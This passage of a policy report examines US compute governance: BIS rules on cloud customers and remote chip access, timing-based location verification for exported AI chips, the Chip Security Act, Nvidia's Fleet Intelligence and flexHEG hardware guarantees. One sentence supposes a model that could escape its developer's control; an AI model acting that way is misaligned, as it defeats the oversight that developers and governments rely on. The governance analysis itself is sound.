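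BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is its count of the main cloud providers. The upper figure also includes every American telecommunications reseller, though BIS thought most of them would not be affected.

### Objections, and an unfinished rule

Internet companies strongly opposed the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), an association of firms that run internet infrastructure, expressed "grave concerns" about the rule's effects on many kinds of companies and on users who value keeping their personal and commercial information private. It also thought the rule would end up harming US national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF agreed with the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed measures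 would be ineffective.

Commerce had heard similar doubts in 2021, when it first asked for views on the hacking order. Some commenters predicted skilled attackers would avoid identity checks. Others thought the threat of account bans would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

The objection that customers can evade checks applies much more to hackers than to AI developers. Someone who needs a server for two days can use a stolen identity and a prepaid card. A developer who needs thousands of chips for months has to sign a contract and pay millions of dollars, so a false identity is harder to maintain, though a shell company might still work. Comments about the burden of checking every foreign customer also have little relevance to a scheme limited to very large ones. Commerce put AI reporting in the same rule as checks on every small account, which exposed the reporting requirement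 to objections that had little to do with AI.

The objection that customers would leave is more serious for AI. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET, which had supported chip controls, called the identity checks an important step but advised BIS to hold off on the AI reporting until allies agreed to adopt matching rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer could avoid American reporting by renting from a provider in Europe or Asia that had bought the same Nvidia chips.

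BIS does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026, so the proposal never gave the government any information about who was training large models. The department could still finish the identity checks, because President Trump's 2021 order remains in force. The AI reports were based on Order 14110, which Trump has revoked, so they would need a new legal basis.

### The return through export law

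The next attempts came through export controls, which address whether a foreign company should have American technology at all. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to look more closely at data centers larger than 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, at 1.25 kilowatts each before cooling. BIS warned sellers about suspicious buyers but did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent the chips.

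The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill, and BIS had argued for it, according to WilmerHale. It has not become law, and without further action it will lapse when this Congress ends.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centers in third countries. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as evidence that the government was split over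 whether to issue the rule.

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the US if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

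12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 of its B300s, or four full racks of the latest B300 systems would exceed it. BIS will review license applications case by case.

For a frontier developer, 758 H100s is a small cluster, little more than a third as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about two years to train a model like GPT-4. The limit applies to the total computing power available at one time, so it also covers companies that rent chips only to run finished models, which Egan and Heim's threshold does not.

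BIS adds up the access that all covered companies have at one data center. It also combines data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among connected sites. The rule does not appear to add up what a single customer rents from unrelated operators, so a Chinese company might avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of several operators for separate jobs.

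### Chips already in data centers

The rule also applies to chips that left the US, or the factory in Taiwan, long ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even if the chip never moves. A data center in Dubai that bought its chips legally for local customers would need a license before it gave Chinese companies access above the threshold. This is true even if another company imported the chips or an American company owns the data center.

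BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. In its view, the October 2023 rule covered any data center that provided more than half of its total compute to one company from a listed country. The examples below show how the two tests work together for a data center outside the US.

| Total H100s | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP of the rented chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
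| 5,000 | 700, shared by several companies | 11.1 million | Below the new threshold and well below half |
| 5,000 | 1,000, shared by several companies | 15.8 million | Needs a license under the new threshold |
| 1,000 | 600, all to one company | 9.5 million | Below the new threshold, but covered by the older test as BIS reads it |

BIS says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves. Many of them had probably relied on the agency's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

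A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to listed-country companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. After that, it could face export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover compute rented from data centers in the US, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Dubai could therefore rent them in Virginia, unless other restrictions prevented it. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify this customer and report a large training run.

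### Customer checks under the new rule

Before shipping, a chip supplier must obtain information under the rule about the data center's KYC checks on its customers, including whether companies or people from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. This is meant to stop a Chinese company from renting through a subsidiary or a newly separated business. National Law Review (2026) adds that suppliers are expected to keep records of these checks. They also have to tell buyers that a later switch to restricted customers would need a license.

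If the data center refuses to answer or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships. The rule relies heavily on this presumption because BIS has few inspectors abroad and no direct relationship with most foreign cloud customers. The presumption gives every data center that wants more Nvidia chips a commercial reason to answer Nvidia's questions.

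The rule may work less well on a data center that already has all the chips it needs. The operator must still comply, but no sale depends on its answers. A company can also lie, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the New York smuggling case suggests.

The rule also covers indirect access. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a license if someone will use the remote access to train or supply models for companies from listed countries. So a Singaporean company that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client could bring the data center under the rule, even if no Chinese company had an account there. To find this out, the supplier would have to check whom the data center's customers serve as well as who owns them.

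BIS allows an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that these systems use information such as past purchases, search history and demographics. A Chinese video app could use an unlimited number of chips to choose what its users see next, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS and the computing power is used for nothing else. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

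That last condition is hard to check because a customer can switch the same H100 from ranking videos to training a language model. Heim's research suggests that a provider could detect from outside when a customer suddenly switches to large-scale training. Telling a recommender from a text-generating model is harder if both are serving users, because the difference lies in the customer's code. The provider may have to rely on the customer's word or ask for more access than cloud customers are used to giving.

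The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to the chips, whoever uses them. BIS considers the risk of diversion high in these countries and can add others to the list. When it reviews an application, it will consider the country's export controls and how well its officials cooperate with American investigators. Exempt American companies must file monthly reports listing each product, its TPP, the quantity and the companies involved. Over time, these reports could give BIS a partial register of where American companies keep their chips in the five countries.

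### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out time on a chip is a service, and BIS had told companies for years that its regulations did not cover this service because the provider sends no controlled item to the user. WilmerHale also notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. A data center that challenged the rule could use both BIS's past statements and its lobbying against the agency.

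BIS has designed the rule to look like a control on hardware. A supplier needs a license to ship a chip that it knows will serve a restricted purpose, and export law has long contained restrictions of that kind. This requirement probably has a stronger legal basis than the agency's claim that a foreign operator "transfers" a chip by taking on a new customer, even when the chip stays in the same rack. The legal basis for the 90-day licenses looks weaker still, since WilmerHale could not find an existing prohibition from which they would exempt a data center.

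Many foreign data center operators that depend on American chips may comply despite the legal doubt, because even if they won in court, they would still need future licenses or a supplier willing to sell to them. But a successful challenge could limit the rule to new sales. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the uncertainty.

### Finding out who trains models, or denying access

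The 2023 and 2024 proposals and the rule now in force all require someone to check cloud customers, but they give governments very different things.

| | 2023 research proposal | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern | Anyone using a very large amount of compute | All foreign customers | Companies from China and other listed countries |
| Where the chips are | With American providers at first, later with allied ones too | With American providers and in US data centers | In data centers outside the US |
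| Threshold | Total compute used to train GPT-4 | None for identity checks; left to later guidance for training reports | 12 million aggregate TPP |
| What government learns | Which large customers look risky | Which foreign customers train large models | What suppliers and license applicants disclose |
| Main restriction | Can pause access for customers that break the rules | Can restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks | No access above the threshold without a license |
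| Status in December 2026 | Published | Unfinished | In force since November 19, 2026 |

A government that wants to know about dangerous training runs needs the first kind of scheme. The country where a developer has its headquarters is weak evidence of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Under the 2026 rule, a French, Emirati or American company can rent 100,000 chips without triggering the threshold, provided it isn't doing the work for a company from a listed country. In some cases BIS would learn how many chips a supplier sent to the data center, but it would learn nothing about the model. The customer checks in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered American developers too.

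The earlier proposals were also hard to apply to companies like Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centers and so have no outside customer to identify. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might have to monitor and record their own use, but this would lose the main benefit of an independent cloud provider, which is that someone other than the developer counts the chip-hours.

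The 2026 rule limits China's computing power much more than Egan and Heim's scheme would have. Under their scheme, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could have passed the checks and kept renting. They thought this was acceptable because the government could watch how the company used the chips and step in later. The government has now largely given up that chance by refusing access from the start, though case-by-case licenses leave some room for their approach. For instance, BIS could approve a rental on the condition that the data center reports the customer's total compute each month.

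The rule will now test Egan and Heim's warning that restrictions would push Chinese customers toward other suppliers. Because it covers foreign-made servers that contain American-controlled chips, few providers outside China can offer an equivalent service without falling under it. Huawei's production is also limited. In the short run, Chinese companies are therefore more likely to face higher costs or look for hidden capacity than to find a legal substitute. Customer checks are weakest for hidden capacity, since an operator running smuggled chips won't ask who owns its customers or answer a supplier's questions.

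## Location verification for exported chips

After a chipmaker sells a chip abroad, US officials can't easily tell where it ends up. A Malaysian distributor may install it in Kuala Lumpur, as stated in the export papers, or relabel it and ship it to Shenzhen. BIS has few inspectors, and smugglers may be able to fool them. Customer checks don't solve this, because they depend on the buyer answering honestly.

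Location verification means checking that an exported chip is somewhere the export rules allow. GPS is unreliable for this because satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The signals are also easy to fake, and in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne cite researchers who did it for about $200. Internet addresses don't reliably show a chip's location either, because cheap tools can disguise them. Brass and Aarne recommend timing how long the chip takes to answer a message.

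### Timing a reply

The method relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof by which a chip shows its identity to a distant server. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip, which uses the key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the secret one. The other requirement is a set of servers in known places, which researchers call landmarks. A check works like this:

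1. The computer that houses the AI chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. AI chips can't usually go online by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes messages back and forth.
2. The landmark sends a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
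4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, which contains the least delay from congestion.
6. Other landmarks in the region do the same and combine their results.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2) × 200

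Suppose a chip replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 ms. The signal took 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away. A reply from there would take at least 25 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is close to the landmark, but a slow answer is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in a Kuala Lumpur data center with a poor connection. The system works best when the owner has to show that the chip is in a permitted country, and repeated failures to do so should prompt further investigation.

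The IAPS study applied the formula to real network measurements between cities. The first two rows below show its main example, in which a Japanese company either installs a chip in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The third row uses another measurement from the study.

| Chip | Landmark | Round trip | Maximum distance | Actual distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Osaka | 9.3 ms | 933 km | About 400 km | Not in China |
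| Shanghai | Osaka | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | About 1,400 km | Could be in China |
| Shanghai | Seoul | 356 ms | 35,600 km | About 900 km | None, since no two places on Earth are that far apart |

The estimate for Tokyo is more than twice the true distance, but it still rules out China, which lies outside the circle. The internet can badly distort the result. Seoul's connection to Shanghai, for example, was about as slow as its connection to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the estimate, whatever the cause.

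### Accuracy, servers and cost

Networking researchers had developed most of these techniques for other purposes, such as checking that a cloud company kept its customers' data in the country it had promised. CNAS brought the idea to chip policy in January 2024 with *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The IAPS study, which Aarne also co-wrote, came out later that year and gave location checks their most detailed treatment. CNAS returned to the subject in December with a primer on securing the chip supply chain.

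An unsigned plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, later turned the study into a design, drawing on interviews with seven professors. It cites a 2022 experiment by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that used 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe to within about 100 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) reached similar precision across much of the United States with 450 landmarks, using a method that still works if some landmarks report false times.

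Both experiments improved on the simple formula through calibration. They first timed signals between landmarks a known distance apart to measure the actual speed of the local network. The unsigned plan suggests a curve that holds for about 95% of these test measurements. This gives a smaller circle, but the computer would be farther away than the curve allows in roughly one case in twenty, so the plan recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before anyone acts on them.

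A more cautious regulator could instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest possible speed, at about 300 km per millisecond, but the circles would then grow by half. Based on some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought the test might then fail to clear chips in permitted places more than half the time.

Showing that a chip is not in China takes fewer landmarks than locating it to within 100 km. A few would be enough for all of South America, which is far from any restricted country, while cities in East Asia might need one each. IAPS estimated that several dozen would cover the world, and that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty landmarks would therefore cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, in line with the study's estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

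A later IAPS estimate is much higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports it as 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The earlier figure now looks optimistic, but even the top of the new range is only about the price of 400 H100s. CSET found in September 2026 that timing checks were the cheapest option before Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

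Developers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a government might not have to install its own. The demonstration also suggests that the H100 needs no new hardware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute reaches the same conclusion from Nvidia's documentation, which shows that the processors already contain the necessary key. But a demonstration with cooperative owners can't establish how often the system would raise false alarms across thousands of data centers, which a government would need to know before punishing anyone.

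### What timing checks can't establish

Indirect routes and network congestion make the location estimate less precise, which matters most near borders. Much of South Korea's population, for example, lives close to North Korea. The unsigned plan recommends more landmarks in such places, or a secure form of satellite positioning where owners agree to install an antenna.

The chip's key also has to stay secret, because anyone who copied it could impersonate the chip from somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they recognized up to 100% of the chips they had measured before. The method may do worse on a million chips, since the chance that two look alike rises with their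 number.

A chip that doesn't respond to a timing check may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, behind a strict firewall or out of order, so the missing response doesn't prove where it is. Avellar (2026), in the IAPS guide *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage. A missing response can still be a useful lead, for instance if none of the 2,000 chips in a shipment ever comes online. Avellar suggests using timing checks as a first screen and sending an inspector, or asking for a live video tour, when something looks wrong.

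How much these weaknesses matter depends on the opponent. IAPS uses a classification from the January 2024 CNAS report that sorts opponents by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. An established company has a lot to lose and probably wouldn't risk cheating. A shell company might try, but it would have to keep its story consistent through every check. A government that doesn't care about getting caught could probably defeat the system. IAPS claims only that such a government would have to spend more to cheat and would sometimes fail. It compares the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

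That standard is reasonable for export enforcement, where the alternative is often no check at all. It would be too low for a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers propose, because the parties would include the governments best able to cheat.

Location verification also can't identify who is using a chip. A cluster in Malaysia could pass every location check while its operator rented all of it to a company in Beijing, so customer checks would still be necessary.

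### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On May 15, eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill that would have required chipmakers to include location-verifying technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Neither bill specified a method. Chipmakers would have had 180 days after enactment to comply.

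According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill also excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. It required a feasibility study before more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, could be adopted.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation did not require anyone to act.

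The bill's central requirement was already loosening that month. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated July 15, listed several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls its chips
- "ping-based" location checks through a trusted landmark server
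- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves.

The third option is the method in the IAPS study and uses the same term, "landmark," although networking researchers had used that term for years. A chipmaker could now comply without using this method.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, days after the Justice Department charged three people with diverting servers to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the committee's version would also make chipmakers tell the government about credible signs of diversion. The committee's version would keep audits and inventories as an option and give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism would have to reveal diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable," using techniques feasible on the day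 the bill becomes law.

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones. An operator who knows the date can move chips in or out before the inspector arrives. The text also appears to leave out most chips already abroad, because it applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. An H100 that has been in a foreign data center since 2023 would need no mechanism unless it changed hands.

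The version that congressional leaders have agreed to put into the annual defense bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. Negotiators had not published the final text by December 5, so neither chamber had passed it. The Act is still a proposal, but its prospects are very good.

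| Version | What would satisfy it | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Technology that verifies a chip's location | 180 days |
| March 2026, House committee | Location checks, audits, inventories or another approved mechanism | Up to one year |
| December 2026, defense bill as reported | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Final text not yet published |

Some data centers are kept offline for security, so their chips can't answer a landmark. This is a good reason to allow alternatives, and the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, presents on-site audits as a way to protect these customers.

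An inventory is much weaker evidence than a timed and signed reply. Dummy servers like those alleged in the New York smuggling case might pass an inventory, but they have no key to sign a challenge with. If the Commerce Department accepts inventories from everyone, the law could still miss the kind of fraud that helped build support for it. A better rule would require timing checks for data centers that are online and audits for the rest. The committee's text gives the department enough discretion to write such a rule.

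Location verification also depends on whether the department wants it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. A few months later, President Trump approved H200 sales to China. Congress has since become much keener on restrictions, but the administration would still write the rule on location checks.

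### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

For most of this period the chip industry opposed mandatory tracking. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full study of technical feasibility before any mandate. In March 2026 the SIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

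Nvidia was meanwhile building software that could provide much of what location verification requires. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which helps data-center operators monitor the temperature, power use and health of their chips and can also show which country the chips are in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates location partly from network delay, the same kind of evidence IAPS had recommended.

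Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was a poor tool against smuggling at first because customers chose whether to install it. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something to hide could decline. The program that runs on the customer's servers only reads data and can't switch a chip off. Nvidia published the program's code so that customers could inspect it, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* adds that the service is free.

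In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring the software of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. On November 12, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the Act's requirements. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

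On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require all "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the announcement came in the week Huang was due to answer questions from Congress about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Huang had just returned as chief executive after resigning over ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling.

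This counts as adoption, and it is the furthest that location verification has come anywhere. How much it will achieve is unclear for several reasons:

- Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or any starting date.
- The requirement applies only to neoclouds. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has traced restricted chips to China through shell companies and research projects, which would not be covered.
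- The 100,000 chips are fewer than the median estimate of how many smugglers brought into China in 2024 alone, and they probably belong mostly to customers with nothing to hide.
- Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, Fleet Intelligence collects data without this proof of identity.

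The last gap looks avoidable, because the earlier demonstration used H100s. Closing it would matter a great deal, since many of the known smuggling cases involve Hopper chips.

Even without penalties, Nvidia has the same leverage over neoclouds here as under the remote-access rule, because they want more of its chips. But that leverage doesn't help with chips that change hands before they reach a data center.

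If the Act passes with the committee's wording, the Commerce Department can require only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. After its announcement, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that software checks fail that test, because it is imposing them on its own customers.

### Objections

Security specialists worry that mandatory tracking would create new ways to attack the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares such tracking to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access. The Clinton administration promoted the device in the 1990s, but only one commercial phone ever used it. The Center also argues that location checks are brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale.

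The comparison is strained, because the Clipper chip would have let officials listen to private calls, whereas a landmark receives a signature and a time and doesn't need to see any of the customer's data. Location verification still carries some risk. Owners would have to install new software and let outside messages through their firewalls, and the combined results would map the world's AI data centers, which would be valuable to foreign spies. Publishing the code helps address the software risk, but the map needs separate protection.

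The CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry's testing condition is impossible to meet, because trade groups want proof that the system works at a global scale before anyone deploys it, and only deployment at that scale can provide the proof. The Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop." The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But anyone running a large data center on smuggled chips would have to fake the location of many thousands of them at once, which makes even software a useful deterrent.

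The trade groups are right that the error rate is unknown and could be a serious problem. If a million chips each reported once a day and one honest report in a thousand looked suspicious, BIS would face 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than it could investigate. Repeating the checks would remove many of them, though not those caused by a data center's permanently slow connection. The uncertainty is an argument for starting with a trial in a few countries, where officials could compare the results with inspections and learn more than they would by waiting two years for more studies.

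Honest buyers would have to set up the connection and explain any failures. IAPS argues that they could still gain overall if governments trusted the results enough to drop broader restrictions. For example, BIS could take the license exemption that American companies in Malaysia have under the remote-access rule and extend it to Malaysian companies whose chips regularly proved their location. Without such a reward, a Malaysian buyer would still need a license and would also have its chips tracked.

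Chipmakers fear losing sales. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking, and that even friendly governments might be tempted to buy them. It objects especially to the bill's suggestion that the US might later require checks on what customers are computing. That objection is fair, because customers may reasonably accept a location check but reject any inspection of their work. If the checks cover only location, the threat to sales is limited for now because Huawei can make and export few chips. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on foreign neoclouds suggests that the company no longer expects large losses, or that it fears Congress more.

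In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia was about to start selling there again. Transformer attributes the suspicion partly to the American tracking bill. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or "kill switches" (mechanisms for disabling a chip remotely) and argued that both were bad ideas. Timing checks require neither, but that may not reassure a government that distrusts the country supplying the software.

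China's distrust now costs Nvidia less than it did then, because the company has few legal sales left to lose there. People who buy smuggled chips have no official channel for complaints.

The dispute over kill switches will probably continue, because the Act would help officials find a diverted chip but give them no way to disable it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. The bill would require operators to have a license to run advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before going online.

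## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed tamper-protected device, fitted to an AI chip, that checks the chip's use against rules that the responsible parties can update. A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it computes. A flexHEG could confirm to a foreign government that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model, data or code. Some versions could also stop a run that exceeded that size.

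### Chips that limit their own use

Companies already sell hardware that restricts what its owner can do with it. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two examples. Apple designs iPhones to block apps from outside its App Store, and Nvidia has limited how fast some of its gaming chips can mine cryptocurrency, to keep enough of them available to gamers.

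In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using chips to verify AI training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the method. At random moments the system would copy the chip's memory and securely store a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy does. An auditor could later ask for the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one copy to the next. A developer who had hidden part of the training would have trouble producing copies that match both the fingerprints and the explanation. But the auditor would see the developer's most valuable secrets, and checking the material could take skilled engineers a long time.

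Two January 2024 reports, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, looked at preventing unwanted uses as well as detecting them. Both discussed chips that would need a regularly renewed license to keep working normally. RAND also described a "fixed set," a group of chips that could exchange data at high speed only with one another. A customer with a set of 64 chips, for example, could run finished models or train small ones, but couldn't combine several sets into a cluster for frontier training.

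The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had shown interest in this kind of limit when, alongside its October 2023 chip rule, it requested comments on technical ways to stop exported chips from training large models in clusters. RAND's subtitle refers to solutions that would "exempt items otherwise classified" as controlled chips, so a chipmaker might have gained easier exports by building in a limit. BIS received 41 comments on the rule as a whole. CSET's *Response to October 17 2023 AC/S IFR Request for Public Comment* discussed how to detect the training of large models in the cloud, and the government took that idea further in its January 2024 proposal on cloud customers. None of BIS's later chip rules appears to have created an exemption for chips with built-in limits.

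A limit fixed at the factory goes out of date, just as a compute threshold does. David "davidad" Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept was meant to solve this by letting governments change the rules without replacing the hardware. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) added the demanding requirement that nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the chip. If that worked, governments would not need chip registries, location tracking or inspections.

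The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, then commissioned three reports on the idea, dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the original vision is probably infeasible for early versions, because a chip can't recognize malicious intent and nobody could justify complete trust in a new device before it had seen wide use. This is a significant concession, since Dalrymple is one of the report's four authors. Inspectors would have to visit some chips, which would require a registry of the chips' owners and locations.

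### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the machine and checks what the chip does. The secure enclosure is a sealed casing that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock" design, in which everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor.

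An AI chip's reports of its work might be false even if its traffic is monitored. One way to detect this is to repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 blocks that do its arithmetic, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could recheck the work of one block. If it rechecked 1 in 192 calculations and a developer had falsified 1,000 of them, the chance of missing all 1,000 would be about 0.5%.

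Manufacturers have protected small encryption processors with secure enclosures for decades. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts immediately. For example, if someone cuts an electrical mesh in its wall, the enclosure could delete the secret key with which the device signs its certificates. It could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage or, more experimentally, with nanothermite, a material that gives off intense heat when ignited.

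AI chips are harder to enclose than encryption processors because they produce so much heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an attacker could get in through any opening for air or liquid cooling. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but technicians would have to open it more often, and one break-in would expose many chips.

Rival governments would also have to trust that the guarantee processor contained no hidden means of spying or control. Its designers would publish the design and code, and inspectors could examine randomly chosen processors under a microscope to check that they matched the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same check and decide by majority vote.

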